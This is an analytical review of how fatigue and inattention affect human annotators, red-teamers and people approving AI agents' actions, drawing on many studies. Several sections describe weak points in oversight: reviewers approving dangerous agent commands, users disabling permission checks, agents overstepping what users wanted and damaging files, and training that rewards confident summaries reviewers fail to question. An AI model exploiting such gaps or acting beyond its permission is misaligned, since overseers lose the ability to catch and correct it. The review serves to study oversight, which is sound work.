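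Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Temporary states such as tiredness may have contributed, but this finding isn't evidence that they did. In PRISM, the researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange. They attributed 39 to missing or unsettled opinions. Only four looked like confusion or careless reading, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that repeated the user's prompt. The researchers sorted the cases by content, not by how long the annotator had been working, so the sorting doesn't show whether fatigue contributed to any of them.

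### A million small decisions about search results

The strongest evidence of drift comes from people who rate web pages for Microsoft's search engine. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed several hundred thousand of their ratings, from about 20 combinations of language and region. Judges saw a query and a page and rated the page bad, fair, good, excellent or perfect, and the researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The judges had read tens of pages of guidelines and passed a test, and auditors continued to check their work. The judges earned an hourly wage, so they had little reason to rush.

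The researchers defined a session as a run of labels with no break longer than an hour. Queries and pages appeared in random order within each session, and the statistical model accounted for differences in how strict judges were. Scores rose by 1.09 points per hour. Neighbouring grades are 25 points apart, so this is equivalent to one label in 23 moving up a grade with each hour of work. With each label, the difference between consecutive scores shrank by 0.016 points and labelling time fell by 0.16 seconds.

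Thomas and colleagues think fatigue is the most likely reason that judges get faster and their scores become higher and more alike. Judges are supposed to check several qualities of a page, such as its expertise and whether it suits the user's location, and a tired judge may find it easier to assume the page is good enough. Growing fluency would explain the speed, but not necessarily the change in scores. The researchers concede that the button layout may have made good scores easier to click.

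Practice could still explain much of the speed-up. The study's estimates of the rise in scores, 0.013 points per label and 1.09 points per hour, imply that judges made about 84 labels an hour, or one every 43 seconds. If each label took 0.16 seconds less than the one before, that time would reach zero after about 270 labels, so the speed-up must level off in long sessions, as gains from practice usually do. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that labelling times dropped over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session, which is too early for much fatigue.

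The effects of time of day and day of the week are a bigger problem for the fatigue explanation. Hourly averages ranged from 3.8 points below the overall mean to 2.7 above it, and were highest in the morning and early afternoon and lowest between 2 and 6 a.m. Scores also varied by about a point in either direction over the week. They were generally higher near its start, though American judges were much more generous at weekends and Spanish judges were very strict on Mondays. Thomas and colleagues suggest that mood may explain the daily pattern.

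Judges were harshest in the middle of the night, which doesn't fit the idea that tiredness makes them generous. Scores rose within sessions most strongly around 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., but at night they fell the longer people worked. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a combination of fatigue and other effects of time explains this pattern. Tiredness may make people lenient by day and harsh by night, though a theory that allows for both doesn't predict much.

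The analysis also tracked scores, not mistakes, so it can't show whether judges became too lenient or started out too strict. The drift was small compared with the differences between judges. Even after allowing for it, the middle half of the judges spanned 13 points. Those differences do less harm if pages are assigned at random, but a shared drift of one point per hour could matter when comparing two versions of a search engine, which typically differ by a few points at most.

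In April 2021, one of Bing's measures of search quality, which normally moved by about 0.1 points a day, fell by nearly 1.5 points almost overnight. The team traced the fall to labels from a few days, mainly from a few countries. They found no change in the judging system or the workload, and the score returned to normal when they collected new labels.

A major religious festival had started at the time of the fall, which mostly affected countries where many people observe it. Thomas and colleagues suspect that judges were tired or hungry, but acknowledge that they can't know without interviewing the judges. Some judges may also have taken time off, leaving different people to do the work. Either way, this is the sort of shared error that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk worry about in preference data. Labels from a different week averaged it out, although tens of thousands of labels a day had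 not.

Some Bing judges compare two pages of search results side by side, a task much like comparing two AI answers. Across more than 50,000 labels, experienced judges preferred the page on the left slightly more often, by about 2%. In a test with 1,000 untrained people, 32% preferred a page with a garish green background when it was on the left and 21% when it was on the right. Under the drift-diffusion model, this kind of bias should grow when people hurry. Thomas and colleagues suspect that tired judges may be more prone to order effects, but their data came from too many different experiments to test this properly.

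### Three students and 3,565 tweets

For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three students label tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. After training, the students worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets each. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last on Randolph's kappa, where 1 means annotators always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as they would by chance.

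The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear increase for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot.

However, runs of this length could also come from a change in the mix of tweets, even if the students read every one carefully. In the finished dataset, 15% of the labels are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. Labels in those proportions, in random order, would produce an average run of about 1.6. If a batch contained fewer positive tweets and equal numbers of the other two kinds, the average would approach 2.

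Speed doesn't explain the fall in agreement. The median time per tweet dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came before agreement fell. Students also spent roughly as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students who worked at the same time had similar energy levels and applied similar standards to doubtful cases. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but they could still have discussed them if they were in the same room. If they sometimes worked together early on, their early agreement may have been unusually high, and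 the later figures would be closer to what independent annotators produce.

The later batches also coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, so the students may have been stressed or distracted. Fatigue from the labelling itself is less plausible because, although the last batch took a month, labelling 500 tweets at nine seconds each is only about 75 minutes of work. It seems more likely that the students lost interest, were busy with other things, or gradually forgot what they had agreed in training.

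Annotators sometimes say that they get tired. Those who labelled 3,000 Bengali memes for *BanglaMemeX* (2026) reported that beyond about 40–50 memes a day they became less attentive and found sarcasm and offensiveness harder to judge. The project therefore capped the daily workload and required a 10–15 minute break after every 45–50 minutes of labelling. The reports are useful first-hand accounts, but the project did not base the cap on a measured loss of accuracy.

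### Changing the order on purpose

Experiments can separate the effect of the order of the work from the effect of its content. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they marked tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. One group judged up to 50 tweets for hate speech and then judged the same tweets for offensive language. Another group did the reverse.

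People were less likely to label a tweet as offensive or as hate speech when that question came second. They marked 59.0% of tweets as offensive when asked about this first and 54.4% when asked second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%. Models also did worse at predicting the offensive-language labels from the second round. Kern and colleagues offer fatigue as a possible explanation, though they saw no similar pattern for hate speech.

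Two other groups answered both questions about each tweet before moving to the next. The group asked about hate speech second also marked it less often than the group asked about it first (28.2% against 29.6%), although both were equally far into the task. Question order can therefore explain most of the earlier difference in hate speech labels without any fatigue. For offensive language, these two groups hardly differed, so fatigue may have contributed to the drop from 59.0% to 54.4%. But the annotators had also seen all the tweets before, and judging them for hate speech first may have changed what they considered offensive.

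People's scores also depend on the item they have just seen. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined ratings of machine translations in sets of 100. Controlling for translation quality, they found that reliable workers gave slightly higher scores after a high score and lower ones after a low score. When the previous score was one standard deviation higher, the next was higher by 0.044 in the first third of the set and by 0.015 in the last third.

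If tired workers relied more on their previous answer, the effect should have grown. Mathur and colleagues think workers were learning how to use the scale. Thomas and colleagues found something similar among the Bing judges, whose first label influenced roughly the next ten. The start of a session is a poor baseline for measuring fatigue because people are still adjusting to the task.

The translation study also shows that averaging several workers' ratings does not always remove such an effect. Everyone rated a given set in the same order, so a translation that followed a good one had the same advantage with every worker. Translations that followed good ones scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed bad ones when one worker rated them, and 0.12 higher when 15 workers' ratings were averaged.

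### Workers who stay accurate

Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, expected people who repeat the same small tasks for months to get worse at them. They analysed about nine million labels from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Some workers described parts of images, some wrote questions and answers about images, and some checked other workers' answers. The researchers focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, and judged most of the work by whether a majority of three other workers accepted it.

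Average accuracy hardly changed between the start and end of a worker's time on a task. It went from 97.9% to 96.6% for picture descriptions, from 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and from 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. Workers who checked answers became about 25% faster, taking 3.4 seconds per answer instead of 4.5. The descriptions became slightly more repetitive, and about 7% of the workers who wrote them relied on stock phrases that would fit almost any picture.

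Like the Bing judges, these workers became faster and more uniform, but they stayed accurate. Hata and colleagues attribute the change to practice. This weakens the argument that faster, more uniform ratings are a sign of fatigue, but doesn't refute it, because the two studies cover very different periods. The Bing study covered hours within a session, while Hata and colleagues divided each worker's whole time on the task into percentages, so a worker who got worse every afternoon and recovered every morning could look stable.

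The workers could also stop whenever they liked, unlike raters who have to finish an eight-hour shift. In a second experiment, with 1,134 people, Hata and colleagues rejected work from some people if they got less than 96% of recent test questions right, and from others only below 70%. Average accuracy stayed between 93% and 95% whatever the threshold, so a stricter standard didn't make people noticeably more careful. But of the 267 workers who faced the stricter threshold and could see their rating, 200 quit once it fell below 96%. If tired workers leave in the same way, the labels from those who stay will look stable even though fatigue is common.

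The tasks were also easy. Deciding whether zebras in a picture have stripes takes a few seconds and has an obvious answer. Comparing two long answers from an AI system leaves much more room to skip things. The results are good evidence that repetitive work doesn't inevitably ruin accuracy over weeks or months, but much weaker evidence about how accurate a rater is in their fifth consecutive hour of work.

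The table begins with the work most like preference labelling.

| Study | Task | Measured change | Was fatigue isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Choosing between chatbot answers | Models' scores shift when later votes count | No; the conversation changes as well |
| Ghafouri and colleagues | Scoring the harm in prompts | Filtering inconsistent annotators flips 18.6% of majority verdicts | No; it compares people, not times |
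| Thomas and colleagues | Rating search results | Scores rise 1.09 points per hour and become faster and less varied | No; practice and time of day may contribute |
| Abdulmumin and colleagues | Labelling sentiment in tweets | Kappa falls from 0.92 to 0.60 | No; scheduling and exams changed too |
| Kern and colleagues | Marking offensive tweets | 59.0% when asked first, 54.4% when asked second | No; the second group had already judged the same tweets for hate speech |
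| Mathur and colleagues | Rating translations | Influence of the previous score falls from 0.044 to 0.015 | No; the change suggests learning |
| Hata and colleagues | Describing and checking images | Average accuracy changes by about one point | No; workers could stop when tired |

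## Red-teaming and the limits of human effort

A tired rater is still given the next item to label, but a tired red-teamer has to think of the next test herself. She also has to decide whether to keep going after a run of unsuccessful attempts, and judge how serious a failure is when she finds one. Fatigue, time pressure and stress can therefore affect which weaknesses she looks for as well as how she scores them. A colleague who reviews her work later can correct careless scores but has no results to check for tests she never tried.

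Her rate of discovery has three parts:

serious discoveries per hour = attempts per hour × share of attempts that cause a serious failure × share of those failures that she recognises as serious

If a red-teamer makes five attempts an hour, one in eight causes a serious failure, and she recognises 80% of those failures, she finds 0.5 serious failures an hour. If tiredness reduced all three figures by 30%, that rate would fall by about two-thirds, to 0.17, because the reductions multiply. These numbers are invented for illustration.

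### What an empty report is worth

Suppose that a system has serious failures and a red-teamer spends eight hours looking for them. If discoveries arrive at random, the chance that she finds none depends only on how many she would find on average:

P(no discovery) = exp(−expected number of discoveries)

At a steady 0.5 discoveries an hour, the expected number over eight hours is 4, and the chance of finding none is about 2%. If the rate instead starts at 0.5 and halves about every 83 minutes, it is 0.5 × exp(−0.5t) after t hours. The expected number over eight hours is then 1 − exp(−4), or 0.98, and the chance of finding none is about 37%. Both rates are illustrative.

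"No serious failure found" is strong evidence in the first case but weak evidence in the second. A developer who initially put the chance of such failures at 50% should lower it to about 2% in the first case, but only to 27% in the second. Both red-teamers worked for eight hours, so the developer can't distinguish the two cases by total hours. The table shows the results of dividing the work differently, assuming each new person starts at 0.5 and has different ideas from the others.

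| Who does the work | Rate | Expected discoveries | Chance of finding none | Chance that failures exist after an empty report (50% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 8 hours | Steady | 4.0 | 2% | 2% |
| One person, 8 hours | Decaying | 0.98 | 37% | 27% |
| One person, 16 hours | Decaying | 1.0 | 37% | 27% |
| Two people, 4 hours each | Decaying | 1.7 | 18% | 15% |
| Eight people, 1 hour each | Decaying | 3.1 | 4% | 4% |

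Doubling one person's hours achieves almost nothing if her rate decays like this. Whether a night's rest would help depends on why it decays. She can't have run out of failures to find, because she hasn't found any. If she is tired, her rate may return to 0.5 the next morning. If she has only poor ideas left because she tried her best ones first, the developer needs someone who thinks differently.

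A developer deciding how much weight to give a red-teaming report that lists no serious failures needs to know how the hours were split between people, when each attempt took place and how much the attempts differed. The timing of minor discoveries could also help. If a red-teamer found twelve trivial failures in her first two hours and one in the next six, her rate of serious discoveries probably fell too.

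Effort is especially hard to measure in a public contest. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $300,000 prize fund for people who can make leading companies' models misbehave. The organisers can log every attempt, but not the time an entrant spends thinking before giving up.

### The strain of playing the attacker

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming is hard on people in a way that content moderation isn't, because red-teamers help to produce harmful material rather than only looking at it. Red-teamers imagine what a malicious user would want, play that person in conversation with the AI, document the result and start again. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor".

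The paper collects earlier interviews and press accounts in which red-teamers describe poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, hypervigilance and moral injury, which is guilt or shame over acts that violate one's own values. In one of the interview studies, people felt worse about themselves the better they were at the work. These accounts show that some red-teamers suffer, but they don't measure how common this is.

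Red-teaming can distress people even though they know that no one is being hurt. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. The participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew that she wasn't real. The response was weaker when they could only exchange text with her, and most people also red-team chatbots through text.

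The paper's suggestions for coping come from other professions. Actors have routines for getting out of character, and a red-teamer could similarly keep a separate username and chat application for adversarial work. Journalists who handle graphic footage watch themselves for warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines. Employers can vary therapists' caseloads. These suggestions are sensible, but Pendse and colleagues reason by analogy and don't test whether any of them help red-teamers.

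*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) adds that support from people in similar roles may be among the most effective protections. Such support is hard to arrange for red-teamers who work alone or across several organisations, and confidentiality agreements can make them reluctant to talk.

The best measurements come from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). The participants were 20 South Koreans who had studied at regional universities, which many employers and families there look down on. Each filled in questionnaires before and after spending 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to produce prejudiced statements about people like themselves.

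Distress and negative feelings both rose, with effect sizes of about 1.1 and 1.0. These measure the average change relative to how much the change varied between people, so they are not comparable with the much smaller effects in the stress experiments described earlier. Positive feelings and personal self-esteem stayed about the same. Five of the 20 participants had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

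The study had no comparison group, so some of the distress may have come from thinking about past discrimination rather than from the red-teaming. The subject was also unusually personal, and someone testing whether a model will write malicious code may feel no such distress. But the researchers had excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might have reacted more strongly. The study didn't measure whether the distress lasted.

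Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10, mental demand at 7.0, frustration at 5.8 and time pressure at 5.5. That is a heavy workload for 45 minutes, but workload isn't the same as fatigue, and most participants were evidently still willing to continue. Fourteen of the 20 said the session was too short and were disappointed to stop, while only one asked to finish early.

### How strain might change the search

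Nobody appears to have published data on how red-teamers' success, or the variety of their attempts, changes with session length, so the decaying rate in the example above is only a possibility. In Kim and colleagues' sessions, most participants struggled at first, then became much more successful once they had produced their first harmful output. Those sessions were too short to show what happens after several hours.

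This improvement doesn't help a red-teamer who never has a first success. Suppose that people make 0.25 discoveries an hour before their first success and one an hour afterwards. Over eight hours they average 5.4 discoveries. A developer who knew only that average and assumed a constant rate would estimate the chance of an empty report at about 0.4%. The actual chance is 14%, because it depends only on the slower rate before the first success. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants averaged 2.6 successful attacks each, but one of them failed every time, so a developer who had hired only that person would have received an empty report.

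Distress could also lead people to avoid particular subjects. Many participants felt both relieved and frustrated when the chatbot refused to produce prejudice, and some felt hurt or angry when they got it to do so. A red-teamer who feels this way has a reason to drop a line of questioning just as it starts to work. The failures she missed would then be concentrated in the most upsetting subjects, and using more red-teamers would not remove this bias if they found the same subjects upsetting. This is a guess, and participants mostly described pressing on because they thought the work was important.

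*PersonaTeaming* (2026) suggests that red-teamers could protect themselves by working through an invented third person instead of speaking as themselves. That might reduce the strain, but the emotional distance could also lead to fewer discoveries. Kim and colleagues' participants drew many of their best ideas from their own memories of discrimination, and some said that the personal connection kept them engaged. Neither study measured whether emotional distance has this effect.

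Time pressure can also limit red-teaming. *PersonaTeaming* notes that red-teaming in companies competes with everything else that has to happen before a product release. Someone with only an afternoon left will probably repeat what worked on the last model, since a new idea may take hours to develop and still fail. Testers could therefore make many attempts with less variety among them.

In an early Anthropic project, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 online workers and paid most of the workers by the task. Some workers filled in the same template repeatedly, which raised their earnings but taught the researchers little. The models had been trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attacks that involved writing code, so the absence of coding failures in the dataset was not evidence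 that the models were safe at coding.

About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, around 600 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were also much better at attacking than others. The results of a project with hundreds of red-teamers can therefore depend on how tired or stressed a few dozen of them are.

Ganguli and colleagues report that people enjoyed the work. But their well-being survey collected 49 responses from 15 people who reviewed the transcripts afterwards, not from the people who carried out the attacks. The reviewers rated how upset they felt at only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. They could skip any transcript after a preview and earned at least $20 an hour regardless of output, so their experience is weak evidence about attackers on piece rates.

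### How serious is it?

Red-teamers also have to judge whether their attempts succeeded. Kim and colleagues' participants classified 52 of their 82 attempts as successful, 16 as unsuccessful and 14 as too ambiguous to judge. They had particular trouble with replies that presented prejudice as statistical fact. Many felt hurt by these replies but made themselves classify them as safe, because they didn't want their feelings to determine their judgment. Distress may therefore make some people judge more harshly and others, if they overcorrect for it, more leniently.

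Disagreement about severity makes such shifts hard to notice. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate how successful an attack was, agreement among the reviewers and the attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Stanford (2026) describes a study by Kiana Jafari and colleagues in which experts often gave conflicting ratings of the safety of AI replies about mental health. They disagreed most about the most dangerous cases, where users were suicidal or at risk of harming themselves. This disagreement isn't evidence of fatigue, but if rested experts can't agree on how severe a case is, a tired red-teamer who plays it down won't stand out.

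Teams can make part of the decision in advance. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) advises them to agree at the outset on what counts as a violation, and to score the user's request separately from the model's response. A red-teamer in her seventh hour of work still has to judge each case, but she has a written standard to judge it by.

### Handing the search to machines

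Software can now take over much of the search. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. At ten conversations an hour, roughly the pace of Anthropic's online workers in 2022, one person would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Few people could spend that long playing suicidal users without being harmed.

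Automation also makes it easier to measure how much testing was done. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes SIM-VAIL, a system that tested nine chatbots in 810 simulated conversations using 30 user profiles. If the conversations were divided evenly, each chatbot had three with each profile. Readers can see from these figures how thinly the test covered each case, which they can rarely do when a person has explored a chatbot for eight hours.

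An automated system can make many attempts without searching widely. It can generate thousands of variations on one idea, so its rate of new discoveries may also fall, even though it doesn't get tired. People still choose much of what such systems look for. Transluce measured 14 behaviours, and a failure outside that list could appear in the transcripts without affecting any score. If the team chose the list in a hurry the week before a release, any omission would affect all 50,000 conversations.

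People still judge the results, too. Oathout and colleagues recommend that cybersecurity experts decide whether what an AI agent has built is dangerous. In a project of Transluce's size, if software flagged 2% of the conversations and a person spent three minutes on each, the review would take 50 hours. The reviewer would no longer have to invent anything, but would read only the worst material, without the harmless exchanges and failed attempts that break up a human red-teamer's work.

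*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* warned in 2024 that automation could make the remaining human work less visible and divert resources from the people who do it. The results could also become less accurate. A developer could truthfully announce 50,000 tests without recording that one person made every severity judgment in a single week.

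## Oversight that depends on an attentive person

In the largest test so far of whether people examine the problems they are shown, most people approved a permission prompt that contained a problem. Much of the thinking about oversight, from permission prompts to European law, assumes that people will examine such problems. Approving an AI agent's actions ought to be easier than red-teaming, because the approver only has to notice problems that appear on the screen, whereas a red-teamer has to look for them.

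### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired its 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text was different, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 rejected it, the 13.6% mentioned earlier.

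Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, a classifier that reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers stopped only six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it missed, which suggests that some commands looked harmless to both.

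Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may have caused this decline, but the decline accounts for very little of the overall failure. If testers had rejected 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. They would still have missed the other 874, which is 96% of the number they actually missed.

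Rarity could explain many of the early misses. The rested reviewer in the earlier bell-curve example also caught only 17% of bad actions when 2% of actions were bad. The match is a coincidence, since nobody knows what the testers expected or how well they could recognise a dangerous command.

The decline may not mean that testers became less attentive. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say that the command's timing was random. Someone who approves everything instantly gets through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads them. If the dangerous command appeared at a fixed time, careless testers would have been more likely to see it after their fiftieth prompt, and the detection rate would fall with the number of prompts even if nobody's attention changed. Auto mode's detection rate stayed flat, which is some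 evidence that the later commands weren't harder to recognise.

Even if the decline is real, it has more than one possible explanation. Testers with a constant sensitivity of d′ = 2 would produce it if their criterion for rejecting a command rose from about 1.95 to 2.65. The same decline would appear if seven in ten of the testers who read carefully at the start had stopped reading. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers rejected harmless commands at each stage, which would help distinguish these explanations.

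Working on code that wasn't theirs, with nothing to lose, probably made the testers less careful than real users, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result while making auto mode, its replacement for manual review, the default for most of its subscribers, so it had a reason to choose a test that manual review would fail.

Auto mode looks a little less impressive in a different test, reported in Anthropic's earlier engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The article says that auto mode isn't "a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems, which is reasonable, though the testers' results suggest that such careful review is rare.

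### People do reject some things

Anthropic's usage data support the experiment's result, though less clearly. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, which could mean that they aren't reading them or that about 97% of the commands are fine. But when Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

Plans appear less often than commands and are written in ordinary prose, and users may reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that people overlook bad commands. It does count against the idea that users are generally too tired to object to anything, unless most plans appear before they get tired.

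Another experiment got much better results from manual approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to different ways of controlling an agent. Those who approved actions manually accepted 40.3% of the overreaching actions in their prompts, so they rejected about 60%, more than four times the rejection rate among Anthropic's testers. The figures imply that each of 34 participants saw seven such actions instead of one. People who see several suspicious requests in a short session have more reason to keep reading, which may explain the difference, but the actions may also have been easier to recognise.

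Industry calls this problem approval fatigue, which Anthropic's engineering article defines as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity consider it a core weakness of asking for permission action by action. The term is a bit misleading because it describes a behavior but suggests that fatigue causes it, which nobody has established. People would behave the same way if they had become habituated to the prompts or had reasonably decided that the prompts weren't worth reading.

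In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. The paper notes that this affects tools that learn which permissions to grant from a user's past decisions. If a developer approved 200 commands because she was in a hurry, such a tool would become more permissive even though her trust in the agent had not grown.

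### Prompts that attention can't rescue

Often nobody sees a permission prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users may still be paying attention to their work, but they have made one decision that covers thousands of actions they haven't seen.

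*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to make an informed choice. A few cases involved both problems. The paper attributes users' decisions to switch off the prompts to the burden of answering hundreds of them per session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often switching off the prompts leads to damage.

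The uninformative prompts fail for a different reason. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything, and the prompt doesn't show what is in it. A rested developer would learn no more from reading it than a tired one. She could open the script, but doing that for every command could take as long as doing the work herself.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that sending the reviewer more actions to check can reduce safety. This result comes from a simulation, not a study of people.

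### Does overseeing wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the way developers design and deploy agents. They summarise their argument as "Oversight degrades the overseer." The person who approves an agent's actions is usually also its user, who wants the task finished and so has a reason to approve them. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, so people rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

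They also point to a slower process, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more of the work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to take over when the machine fails. A developer who has let an agent make every database change for a year may no longer notice what is wrong with one.

An overloaded reviewer may recover after a break, but skills that have faded over a year are more like a lasting trait than a temporary state, and they come back only with practice.

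The evidence for the slower process is also less direct than the slogan suggests, because much of it concerns people who used AI to do their own work, not people who checked an agent's actions. One study, for example, found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Reviewing might dull a person's skills in the same way, but a developer who reads an agent's code carefully all day is at least practising reading code.

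Mitchell and colleagues are most worried about a feedback loop. Suppose a tired reviewer approves a plan because its summary sounds confident, when an alert reviewer would have questioned it. If the agent's developer counts approval as success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next reviewer will be even less likely to question the plan. This is the same problem as training on tired raters' preferences, with approvals in place of labels. The experiment by Wen and colleagues supports one step of the loop, since training for approval made people accept more wrong outputs, but no one has measured the whole loop.

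Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Good adaptation might mean letting an agent run freely on a throwaway project and reading its plans closely on an important one.

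A second objection is that better explanations and logs would give reviewers what they need. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that an explanation can be wrong and can anchor a reviewer's judgment before she has formed her own view. Explanations also give reviewers more to read.

### Looking without finding

Interviews suggest that people often choose to check AI output less carefully. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without checking it properly. They checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, or when the AI had been right several times in a row. One participant reported being fully aware of this and called it "more of a discipline problem". Others noticed only afterwards. One recalled starting to check again after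 an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Twelve interviews can't show how common each of these is. Someone who skips a check because the stakes are low is managing limited time sensibly if they are right about the stakes, but a reviewer too tired to notice that the stakes have changed isn't making that choice.

Dissanayake and colleagues then watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the supplied tests didn't catch. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Participants had been told that the tests covered only basic functions. The table shows how the 71 attempts with a usable result ended.

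| What happened | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect without recognising it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants missed or failed to fix the defect 43 times. In 37 of those cases they had tried to check beyond what the study required, but not in a way that would reveal the defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, so some of what looks like inattention is probably lack of skill.

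Their performance also improved during the session, from fixing 28% of the defects in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, whereas fatigue would be expected to make it worse. In between, they saw how their earlier solutions had done, and several said this had made them suspicious. Learning and feedback clearly outweighed any effect of tiredness over six tasks, though they could easily have hidden a small one.

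The suspicion may not last. When a defect came right after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, it is a problem for permission prompts, where a reviewer may see hundreds of harmless commands between dangerous ones.

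### Judging with help from an AI

An agent's work is even harder to check when it is beyond the reviewer's knowledge. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges which is right. Its supporters hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who couldn't answer the question alone can still pick the better argument. The judge also reads arguments instead of doing research, which could help someone who is tired.

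In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people recruited online about little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the topic. In the main debate condition, participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of the same model, and chose again. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser that argued for one answer and took questions, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

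The improvement is encouraging but less dramatic than it looks. Guessing would give 50%, and the debate group went from well below that to moderately above it. The two groups finished nine points apart, but the percentages imply 80 to 90 people per group, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

The experiment also tested debate in its least tiring form. Each person judged only one debate, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, a limit that Carro and colleagues set to keep people's attention. A judge who decided 50 such debates in a day would read up to 30,000 words, which would take about two hours at 240 words a minute, not counting time to think. The experiment can't show whether that judge's fiftieth decision would be as good as the first.

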